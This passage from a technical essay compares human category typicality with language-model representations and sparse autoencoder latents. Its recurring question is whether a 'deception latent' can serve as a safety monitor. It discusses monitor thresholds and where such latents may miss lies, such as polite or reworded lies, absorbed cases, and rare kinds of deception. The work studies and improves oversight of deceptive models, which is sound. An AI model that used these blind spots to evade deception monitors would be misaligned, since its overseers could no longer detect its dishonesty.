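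where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Typicality simply rises with $s$. Take an average threshold of 5 and a spread of 1, with invented similarities of 5.25 for bookends as furniture, 8 for a penguin as a bird and 9.5 for a robin. About 60% of people will call the bookends furniture, while 99.9% will accept the penguin and practically everyone the robin. The two birds differ a lot in typicality and hardly at all in membership. Hampton compares this to a teacher who uses the same marks to grade students and to pass or fail them.

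A curve of this kind fits McCloskey and Glucksberg's data well, though not perfectly. In an earlier reanalysis, *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton traced some of the deviations to typicality ratings that reflected an item's unfamiliarity or associations unrelated to membership.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, gave people Rosch's rating task with categories that have exact definitions, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. People still gave graded ratings. Adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798, for instance, although both divide by two. Graded ratings therefore can't show that membership is graded, since people also give them when membership is all-or-nothing.

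Lying may be a category like furniture, where membership depends on similarity and the boundaries are vague, or like odd numbers, where a rule determines membership and some members are only better examples than others. When asked, people do rate some lies as better examples than others, but they do the same with odd numbers, so these ratings alone can't show which kind of category lying is.

### Category boundaries in language models

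To test whether language models share these intuitions, *From Tokens to Thoughts* combined Rosch's ratings from 1973 and 1975 with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to get 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study covered more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method required access to the models' internals.

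To test for category boundaries, the researchers used each model's numerical representations of words to sort the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. All the models did better than chance, averaging about 0.45 for the fixed numbers a model looks up before it processes a word and about 0.55 at the best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and even simple word vectors that predate large models came close to the best layers of modern ones. Categories also appeared early in training, with the score of one 7-billion-parameter model rising from near zero to about 0.45 in the first fifth.

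To test typicality, the researchers measured how closely each item's direction matched the direction for its category's name. If the model's geometry followed human typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" would. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to predict the next word, as today's chatbots are. The layers that best separated the categories matched human typicality less well than the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the model processes context. This complicates monitoring because engineers tend to choose the layer where a probe best separates the classes, and distances within a class may be least meaningful to people at that layer.

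The typicality result rests on one similarity measure applied to isolated words, and a model could represent typicality in a way this measure doesn't detect. The test also didn't include asking the models for typicality ratings, which they might give quite well. *From Tokens to Thoughts* also concludes that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do, because the models' own clusters scored better than human categories on a measure that combines compactness and simplicity. But compactness here means short distances in the model's own space, and the clustering algorithm is designed to shorten those distances, so the comparison put human categories at a disadvantage.

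### Overlapping sets of latents

Dense activations might hide a human-like structure that a sparse autoencoder would bring out, since researchers value latents for matching concepts that people recognise. In August 2026, Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ...", recorded which latents were active on it, and measured the similarity of two words by the overlap of their sets:

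$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If "robin" activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and "sparrow" activates 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share three of the five latents, so the overlap is 0.6. This measure depends only on which latents are active, not on how strongly.

Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, which at 270 million parameters is tiny by current standards. They repeated the tests on seven other open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the clustering scores at the best layer. The Gemma models had six dictionaries each, GPT-2 Small and Llama had two, and Mistral had one.

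| Model | Dense activations | Latent sets, worst to best dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Latent sets recovered human categories about as well as dense activations in the Gemma models and worse in the others. The best dictionary did slightly better than dense activations in the three largest Gemma models, but it had been picked as the best of six, which favors it. The scores are more reliable for comparing methods within one paper than for judging how humanlike a model is. Bolik and colleagues scored the fixed input embeddings at only 0.06 to 0.12, while *From Tokens to Thoughts* reported an average of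 0.45, and the different clustering algorithm may explain part of the gap.

The Gemma dictionaries also give a first hint about how sparsity and width affect the match between sets of latents and human categories. Each model had dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and at each width one version allowed roughly 60 to 150 active latents at a time and another only 10 to 20. The version with more active latents scored higher in all ten comparisons. Among those versions, the wider dictionary scored higher in three models and the narrower one in two, so the sixteenfold change in width had no consistent effect. Part of the sparsity effect may be a measurement artifact, because the overlap between two sets of 15 latents is a cruder measure than the overlap between two sets of 100.

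The latent sets matched human typicality ratings no better than the activations did. Correlations with the ratings were near zero in most categories, across models, layers and types of dictionary. Some scatter is inevitable because Rosch's 1973 data have only about six items per category, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items is typically about 0.45 away from zero, in either direction. Crime, the category closest to what a safety monitor would look for, stood out. In many of the models, the input embeddings ranked crimes roughly in reverse of the human order, while those of Llama 3.1 8B ranked them roughly as people do, though one small category proves little.

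The overlap between latent sets followed the similarities between dense activations at the same layer, though imperfectly. The dictionaries thus mostly preserved the similarities between words already present in the model's activations.

### Yellow shovels

Bolik and colleagues then asked what happens to a noun's latents when an adjective comes before it. A yellow shovel is no less a shovel than any other, so one might expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences, each of which started with a noun and added up to five adjectives, and always compared the latents active on the noun itself. If $S_0$ is the set for the plain noun and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of lost latents is

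$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

If "shovel" alone activates 50 latents and 30 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the loss is 40%. Measured losses were typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective removed the most latents, and losses were larger in deeper layers, reaching about half of the latents after a single adjective.

Sparse autoencoders can keep both sets. Bolik and colleagues also trained some on artificial activations made by adding known feature directions. When two features occurred together, wide enough dictionaries kept nearly all the latents that each feature activated on its own. The losses in real models must therefore come from something missing from the artificial data.

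Several explanations account for part of the loss of latents. Some dictionaries, such as those for GPT-2 Small, have a fixed number of active latents, so each new one replaces an old one. Feature absorption may also contribute, but dictionaries designed to reduce it lost latents in much the same way. Interference between overlapping latent directions may also play a part. Adding random latent directions to the activation for a plain noun caused losses of a similar size in some layers, but these didn't grow with depth as the real losses did.

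Many of the lost latents were still close to active. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer. Of those, around 80% now had a reading close to zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, nearly all such latents were clearly negative. A small drop can turn a latent off, which an on-off measure records as a complete loss. The results would be easier to interpret if they included activation strengths.

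People also probably don't simply add an adjective's meaning to a noun's. Hampton describes an experiment in which people tended to agree that all sofas have backrests but not that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do. Similarly, people think of pets as warm and furry but drop both attributes when they think of a pet fish. Losing some latents when an adjective is added might therefore resemble what people do. But colour has little to do with what makes something a shovel, and half the latents is a large loss. Bolik and colleagues tested only adjectives, so we don't know how many latents other small changes of wording would remove.

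A latent that activates on a plain lie may not activate on a polite or technical one, so a monitor that uses it could miss those lies. Nobody has run the adjective test on words for deception, and the effect may be smaller for a latent that responds to what a whole reply is doing. A team that relies on a single latent should check it on many wordings of the same lie before treating inactivity as a sign of honesty.

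### What a monitor's score can mean

None of the evidence so far supports concluding that a reply is twice as deceptive as another because a latent fires at strength 8 on the first and 4 on the second. *From Tokens to Thoughts* and Bolik and colleagues tested distances and overlaps between words, not whether the strength of a single latent follows degree of membership. The measures they did test barely followed typicality. Strength could also vary for the same reasons that ratings do. For example, a latent for even numbers might fire more strongly on 400 than on 798 because 400 is more common in text.

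Probe scores look more like degrees of membership because they run from 0 to 1, but they have the same problem as the survey about chess. Training pushes a probe's score towards the share of similar training cases labelled "deceptive". Even if the score matches that share, a 0.6 could arise because the labellers disagreed about such cases, or because the label was always clear but the activations didn't contain enough information to recover it. The developers have to decide what counts as deception in the first case, and need a better probe or more context in the second.

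To justify treating the strength of a deception latent as the degree to which a case is deception, a researcher would need cases where all the facts are known, including what the speaker believed and intended. People would judge whether each case is deception at all, separately from how good an example it is. They would make these judgements twice, so that the researcher could distinguish stable disagreement from hesitation. If strength rose with the membership judgements among equally typical cases, that would give some support for treating it as a degree. A latent for something with an exact definition, such as even numbers, would be a useful control. If its strength varied just as much between members, variation in the deception latent would be little evidence of graded membership.

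An operator who only needs an alarm doesn't need degrees of membership, but still has to set a threshold, which determines whether borderline cases are flagged. Suppose 100 replies include 10 plain lies, 10 statements that are true but misleading, and 80 honest answers. With a high threshold, the monitor flags only the plain lies. It catches every deceptive reply if misleading truths don't count as deception, but only half if they do. With a lower threshold, it also flags the misleading truths. That produces no false alarms if they count as deception, and a false alarm rate of 11% (10 of the 90 honest or misleading replies) if they don't. More data about the model won't settle which figure is right, because the two differ only in how someone labelled the ten misleading replies.

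## Feature splitting: how the size of a dictionary changes the level

Researchers can set a threshold on a deception latent only if the dictionary contains one. The width they choose for the dictionary partly determines whether it does and how broad the latent is. If one width gave the right set of latents, researchers could find that width and see at which level its latents represent deception. This looked possible in 2023, but later experiments gave evidence against it. According to a theory proposed in October 2026, a wide enough dictionary contains both broad and narrow latents.

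### Base64 and mathematical prose

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer model. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

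Two of the three latents were easy to interpret: one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. The third made sense only when the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. These distinctions matter to the model's predictions. For example, neighbouring digits usually share a token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The digit latent accordingly supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

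The smallest dictionary had three latents for technical writing, and wider dictionaries had more specific ones, such as a latent for the word "the" in text about machine learning. But the narrower latents did not always fit inside the broader ones. Latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next, so, unlike the categories in Rosch's taxonomies, they did not form a tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries cover roughly the same features with less specific latents. If so, the choice of width matters little, because a small dictionary summarises what a large one describes in detail.

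### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries behave like such maps. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones).

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by copying latents into it from a wider dictionary and measuring the error in the rebuilt activations. If the error falls, the new latent adds information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented the same information, and the combined dictionary counts it twice. In that case, the new latent replaces its counterparts in the narrower dictionary.

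Trying every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Cosine similarity is 1 for two latents with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, adding a new latent tended to reduce the error if its similarity to every existing latent was below 0.7, and to increase it otherwise.

Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half as wide. Adding them to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". The narrower dictionary's error is 3.29 on tokens where that latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap twice as large as in the wider dictionary. So the narrower dictionary mostly missed this phrase rather than covering it with a broader latent.

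The other latents resembled ones in the narrower dictionary, and swapping them in almost always reduced the number of latents active at once. Some had a single counterpart in the narrower dictionary, but others had several. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it contains no new information and has no latent for "blue" or for "square".

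"Blue square" is narrower than both "blue" and "square", which belong to different taxonomies. A wide dictionary might likewise have a latent for lies about money, which combines lying with finance. A search for a general lying latent could miss it, and finding it would not by itself show what the model does with other lies.

### Taking Einstein apart

If wide dictionaries contain such combinations, we should be able to separate them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of all 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary instead of the usual activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four on average to reconstruct each direction.

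The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. To test whether such lists are informative, the researchers gave another language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

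The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width. The meta-SAE worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary. Latents in the wide dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of latents from a narrower one. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's directions. The listed properties would fit other German physicists too, and some of the unexplained 45% may be specific to Einstein.

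Leask and colleagues conclude that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, that many latents in wide ones are not atomic, and that no single width is likely to avoid both problems. They advise researchers to try several widths for each task. Their tests on eight datasets support this advice. For each dataset, they looked for the single latent that best predicted a label, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Accuracy did not rise steadily with width, and the pattern differed between datasets.

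Their evidence comes from two small models and does not include dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. All the GPT-2 dictionaries also had between 35 and 44 latents active on an average token, even though the widest had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest. Perhaps the wide dictionaries combined "blue" and "square" because so few latents could be active at once, rather than because they were wide.

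### The recovery principle

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, called atoms, with nonnegative strengths. They prove that if the strengths vary freely enough, no other dictionary can reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ latents active at once. A dictionary with fewer latents than atoms would sometimes need at least $2K$ active.

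The coloured shapes show why the strengths have to vary. If "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, a blue-square latent is exact only when both are equally strong. With blue at 1 and square at 0.5, its best approximation is 0.75 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125, a tenth of the activation's squared length. Two separate latents leave no error. Using one combined latent is sparser but less accurate when the proportions vary, so whether it is the better choice depends on how much they vary. This is unknown for lying and the settings it occurs in.

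Real dictionaries have fewer latents than the model has atoms, if it has atoms at all. The recovery principle concerns these undersized dictionaries. It guarantees that a well-trained dictionary finds an atom if the atom occurs often enough compared with all the atoms the dictionary has no room for. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ occurs, and let $p_{(j)}$ be that share for the $j$-th most common atom. For a dictionary of width $F$, the guarantee covers atom $i$ if

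$$p_i \ge C\,T(F), \qquad T(F) = \sum_{j>F} p_{(j)}$$

The constant $C$ depends on neither the width nor the number of atoms, but the theorem does not give its value.

A dictionary consisting of the $F$ most common atoms makes errors only when one of the remaining atoms occurs, so its total error is at most roughly proportional to $T(F)$. A well-trained dictionary must do about as well. Failing to represent an atom adds an error proportional to how often that atom occurs. If the atom is common enough, this error alone would exceed the total error that a well-trained dictionary can have, so the dictionary must represent that atom.

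The proof assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents and that any two atoms occur apart reasonably often. Another version of the theorem relaxes the second condition for parent-child pairs, such as "pet" and "cat", where the child never occurs without the parent. The frequency condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with known atoms, trained dictionaries recovered many more of them than the theorem guarantees.

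### Which latents persist in wider dictionaries

If the principle holds, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which search engines can use to find similar texts. For each model, they trained dictionaries on about 90 million texts at nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. They allowed 32 active latents in the narrowest dictionaries and 128 in the widest.

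In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Google's model and 69.4% of those for Nvidia's had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five wider dictionaries. At widths of 16,384 and above, latents that fired on more texts were much more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

Two dictionaries of the same width also differ if their training starts from different random numbers. The table compares this variation with the effect of width for Google's model.

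| Width | Latents with a match in a second run at the same width | Latents with a match in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At a dictionary width of 512, a second training run reproduced nearly all the latents, but only 59% had a match in all eight wider dictionaries, so width changes many of them. At a width of 32,768, two runs on the same data shared little more than half their latents, so much of the apparent effect of width there may be chance variation between runs.

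A match in direction also doesn't guarantee that a latent still covers the same cases. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire on the same input. They also prove that two latents can always fire together in the same proportion but have directions at right angles. When Peng and colleagues compared firing patterns instead of directions, persistence at width 4,096 fell to 59.7% for Google's model and 66.4% for Nvidia's.

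Even this comparison can count a split latent as persistent. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, in an idealised split, a narrow latent that takes over a share $s$ of a broad latent's cases, at typical activation strengths, has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ to it. The similarity is 0.71 if the narrow latent takes over half the cases. Peng and colleagues count 0.7 or more as a match, using a slightly different measure that gives nearly the same value for latents that fire on few texts. A latent could therefore lose almost half its cases and still count as persistent.

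Tests with fixed labels avoid this problem. Peng and colleagues used hierarchies based on the first one or two letters of English words, the country and continent of cities, and the biological classification of organisms from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they picked the single latent that best identified its members and scored it on new examples. The score, F1, is higher when the latent fires on more of the category's members and on fewer other examples. The average score at every level of all three hierarchies was highest at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

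In these hierarchies, wider dictionaries kept broad categories alongside narrow ones. The widest dictionary for Google's model also contained chains of latents such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. If deception behaves in the same way, a wide dictionary could have latents for deception, lies and white lies at the same time, so it would be a mistake to assume that it represents deception at a single level.

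### How the letter "a" disappears and returns

Some broad latents get worse before they get better, which the averages don't show. One example is the latent for words beginning with "a" in the dictionaries for Google's model. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that activate each latent.

| Width | Latent | ah- words | ab- words | ap- words | as- words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
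| 512 | a | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | a | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | ab | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | ap | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | as | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ah | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | ap | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 131,072 | as | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

At width 2,048, the best latent for "a" misses most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as", an effect close to feature absorption. But its direction is still almost the same as that of the "a" latent in the widest dictionary, so comparing directions would not show that anything had changed.

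Peng and colleagues explain the dip with a "molecular model", in which a molecule is a latent that combines several atoms. Suppose texts about cats contain the atoms "pet" and "cat", and texts about dogs contain "pet" and "dog", all at strength 1. With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog". It fires on every pet text, but reconstructs each one as "pet" plus "cat" and "dog" at half strength. With two latents, the best choice is a pet-cat molecule and a pet-dog molecule, which reconstruct both kinds of text exactly, but neither fires on all pet texts. With three latents, the dictionary can have one for each atom, and the general pet latent returns.

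In this example, the third latent doesn't reduce the error, because the two molecules already leave none. It also requires two active latents on each text instead of one. A dictionary that allows few active latents will tend to keep the molecules no matter how wide it is. Separate latents become worthwhile when the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently, or when some texts mention pets in general, but only if the limit on active latents is high enough to allow them.

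The experiments fit this account. Peng and colleagues retrained the dictionaries of widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 with 128 active latents, as many as in the widest dictionaries, and the dip in the "a" latent disappeared. They suggest that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. Consistent with this, Bolik and colleagues found that dictionaries with more active latents matched human categories better at both widths they tried. But a higher limit reduced the share of persistent directions in small dictionaries, from 72.6% to 58.7% for Google's model and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nvidia's at width 4,096.

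The idea of molecules also explains why related latents often have similar directions, since related molecules share a parent atom. Among the latents for "a" and the two-letter beginnings that start with it, the median cosine similarity was 0.14 at width 32,768 and 0.01 at width 131,072, as we would expect if the molecules had split into atoms. But the wider dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to width.

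A latent in a small dictionary can also combine concepts that have little to do with each other. One latent in the 4,096-wide dictionary fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the widest dictionary had separate latents for these. A broad latent in a small dictionary is therefore not always a superordinate category in the psychologists' sense, and an apparent deception latent could mix deception with an unrelated topic such as crime fiction.

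Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues agree that dictionaries contain combined latents, but disagree about whether the combinations go away. The molecular model implies that if a dictionary is wide enough and allows enough active latents, a meta-SAE trained on it should break down its latents much less than it did GPT-2's. Testing this directly would be most useful on a chat model, because embedding models represent what a text is about but don't write replies, so they can't produce lies. The right number of active latents for chat models is also unknown. Peng and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of representation next. They also predict that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet allowed too few active latents, which would make the Golden Gate Bridge latent a molecule that shares an atom for the San Francisco area with its neighbours.

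### What the principle implies for rare concepts

Even if the theory holds for chat models, a dictionary may have no latent for deception because deception is rare in the texts used to train it. In an invented example, the $i$-th most common atom occurs in a fraction $1000/i^2$ of all texts, capped at one half. An average text then contains about 44 atoms, and the frequencies of all atoms beyond the first $F$ add up to about $1000/F$. If we set the unknown constant $C$ to 1, the principle guarantees a latent for any atom that occurs in at least a fraction $1000/F$ of the texts.

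| How often deception occurs | Its rank among the atoms | Width at which the guarantee covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 texts | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 texts | 3,162 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million texts | 31,623 | 1 billion |

The second column gives the width that would suffice if dictionaries always found the most common atoms first and wasted no latents. The third gives the width at which the theorem guarantees success, which is proportional to $C$. The width actually needed is probably between the two and may be far below the guarantee. In this world, the guarantee covers only 64 atoms at width 4,096, whereas almost 3,000 directions persisted in the real dictionary of that width for Google's model.

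Narrow concepts are harder to recover because they occur less often than the broad ones that contain them. If deception occurs in one text in 10,000, and one deceptive text in a hundred is a false expense report, then false expense reports occur in one text in a million. The guaranteed width rises from 10 million for deception to a billion for false expense reports. So even if a dictionary has latents at every level for food, it could have one for deception in general but none for most kinds of deception, because deception is a rare subject.

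Widening the dictionary is an inefficient remedy. When Templeton and colleagues went from 1 million latents to 34 million, the share that never fired on their sample rose from 2% to 65%. The width grew 32-fold, but the number of working latents grew only about elevenfold, from roughly 1 million to 12 million.

Changing the training data could do more. Suppose deception occurs in 9,000 of the collection's 90 million texts, or one in 10,000. Adding 900,000 deceptive texts raises the frequency to one in 100 and leaves the other atoms about as common as before, provided the new texts are otherwise like the old ones. This reduces the guaranteed width from 10 million to 100,000.

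There is some evidence that the choice of data matters this much. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 16,384 on different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across collections. Latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to match. Part of the mismatch must come from random variation between runs. None of these experiments was designed to bring out a particular rare concept.

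The added texts would also have to be varied. If all 900,000 were courtroom dramas, 99% of the deceptive texts would be set in court, and the dictionary might learn a molecule for lying witnesses. The texts would have to show the right kind of deception, too. If the model's own deception is a different atom from deception by con men, stories about con men would not help, and the researchers would need many transcripts in which the model itself deceives someone.

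A team with those transcripts could label a few thousand and train a probe directly. The dictionary would still be useful for finding kinds of deception that nobody had thought to label, but these are probably the rarest kinds, which the dictionary is least likely to recover.

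## Feature absorption: why a general latent misses specific cases

A dictionary with a latent for deception may still miss some kinds of deception every time. In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on cases that a narrower latent represents instead. The sparsity penalty causes this effect, which can be derived from a small invented example.

### How a sparsity penalty makes holes

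Suppose that a model represents lying, the general feature, as a unit vector $\mathbf{g}$, and white lies, the specific feature, as a unit vector $\mathbf{s}$ orthogonal to $\mathbf{g}$. Only the lying feature is active in 8% of texts, both are active in 2%, and the white-lie feature is never active alone. Each feature has strength 1 when active. Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, can reconstruct these activations exactly. In the first, one latent points along $\mathbf{g}$ and the other along $\mathbf{s}$. In the second, one latent points along $\mathbf{g}$ and the other along $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, which covers both features.

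| Text contains | Share of texts | Separate latents: general, specific | Absorbing dictionary: general, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying only | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Lying and a white lie | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average summed activation | | 0.12 | 0.108 |

The penalty is proportional to the summed activation. With separate latents, this sum is 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.12. With the absorbing dictionary, it is 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × √2, or about 0.108. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, so training favours the absorbing one, even though its general latent fires on only 80% of the lies.

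The general latent misses white lies because its encoder subtracts their direction, $\mathbf{s}$, from the general lying direction, $\mathbf{g}$. If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s}$, the latent's value is 1 when lying occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when a white lie is present. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly $\mathbf{g}$, so it doesn't reveal that the latent misses these cases.

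Absorption can also be partial. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, let a fraction $\alpha$ of the general feature's strength move to the other latent. With both features at strength 1, the summed activation on a text that contains both is

$$(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\alpha=0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha=1$, so the penalty favors full absorption over any partial amount. A fixed cap on the number of active latents has a similar effect, because full absorption uses one active latent instead of two, which leaves room under the cap for another latent.

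Splitting replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones, whereas absorption leaves the broad latent in place, and its strongest examples still look right. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent.

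These misses are systematic. A latent that missed a random fifth of all lies would miss five white lies in a row about 0.03% of the time. The absorbing dictionary's general latent misses all five and would keep missing white lies.

### The first-letter test

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested real dictionaries for absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The concept they used was the first letter of a word, for which the right answer is always clear. They first used a probe for each letter to show that the model represents it. They then picked out the latents that best match the letter and looked for words on which the probe is right but those latents do not fire. If another latent fires on such a word and carries the letter's direction, it has absorbed the case.

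*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports that Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption in the last step of their test by switching latents off. The later benchmark suite SAEBench instead measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, which gives more consistent results across layers.

Jin and colleagues recount that Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of dictionaries. More recent measurements show how much absorption depends on the dictionary's settings. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Half capped the number of active latents, and the other half used the penalty from the derivation above. Among the capped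 dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, those with 20 to 40 active latents absorbed 22–32% of the words the probe got right, averaged over the 26 letters. No capped dictionary with 160 or more active latents exceeded 2.4%.

Bussmann and colleagues report a much higher rate, 49%, for a dictionary on the same model with about the same width and an average of 40 active latents. The averaging method may explain part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues weighted every word equally instead of every letter, the rate for their dictionary with 40 active latents was 41%.

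The dictionaries trained with a penalty had absorption rates of at most 7.8%, but this doesn't make them better detectors. When fewer than about 50 latents were active, their letter latents fired on only 9–70% of the letter's words, and no other latent took over the rest. These misses don't count as absorption, but a monitor would still miss the cases. Across all 36 dictionaries, the absorption rate was almost uncorrelated with the plain miss rate (0.15).

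Some misses happen because the model represents a feature only weakly. For example, the latent for "b" often misses Indonesian verbs that start with "ber". Another latent had absorbed only one of the 84 such verbs that the probe got right and the latents missed. By analogy, a deception latent could miss lies in a language less familiar to the model, even in a dictionary with no absorption.

Shi and colleagues list absorption among the documented failures of sparse autoencoders. They also warn that on several common evaluations, dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent fires on every case it should.

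### What absorbs a case

In the derivation, the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Real absorbing latents seldom meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 dictionaries, and none fired only where the letter's latent did. About half the words they fired on didn't start with the letter.

In a dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" missed 682 of the test words that start with "s". Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and one of those latents accounted for 306. That latent fired on "stasis" and "stereotype", but also on "estanding" and "RestController", so it seems to represent the letters "st" anywhere in a word. Where the two latents overlap, the dictionary uses the more specific one.

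Absorption is usually spread across many narrow latents. In a dictionary with 65,000 latents and 40 active at once, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, most of them for a word or word stem, often together with its translations. A deception latent might similarly miss many small groups of cases, which an auditor would struggle to find by looking for one large missing category.

In capped dictionaries, the letter latent often has a positive value before the cap is applied, even on words where it doesn't fire. With 20 active latents, its value was positive on 85–96% of the words where only a narrower latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent, but other latents had higher values. With 80 or more active latents, the letter latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th on these words, so a slightly higher cap would not have made it fire. A monitor could perhaps recover some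 misses by reading the value before the cap is applied, though its false alarm rate is a separate question.

### When one latent can separate a concept

Would a better dictionary avoid the holes, or does the arrangement of the activations make them unavoidable? Zhang and colleagues answer part of this with a theorem. They treat a concept $C$ as a set of points in activation space and call the remaining points $D$. A latent with a ReLU encoder fires on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore separate the concept exactly if and only if

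$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

$\mathrm{Conv}$ is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The bar adds the region's edge. The condition is that the two hulls must not touch.

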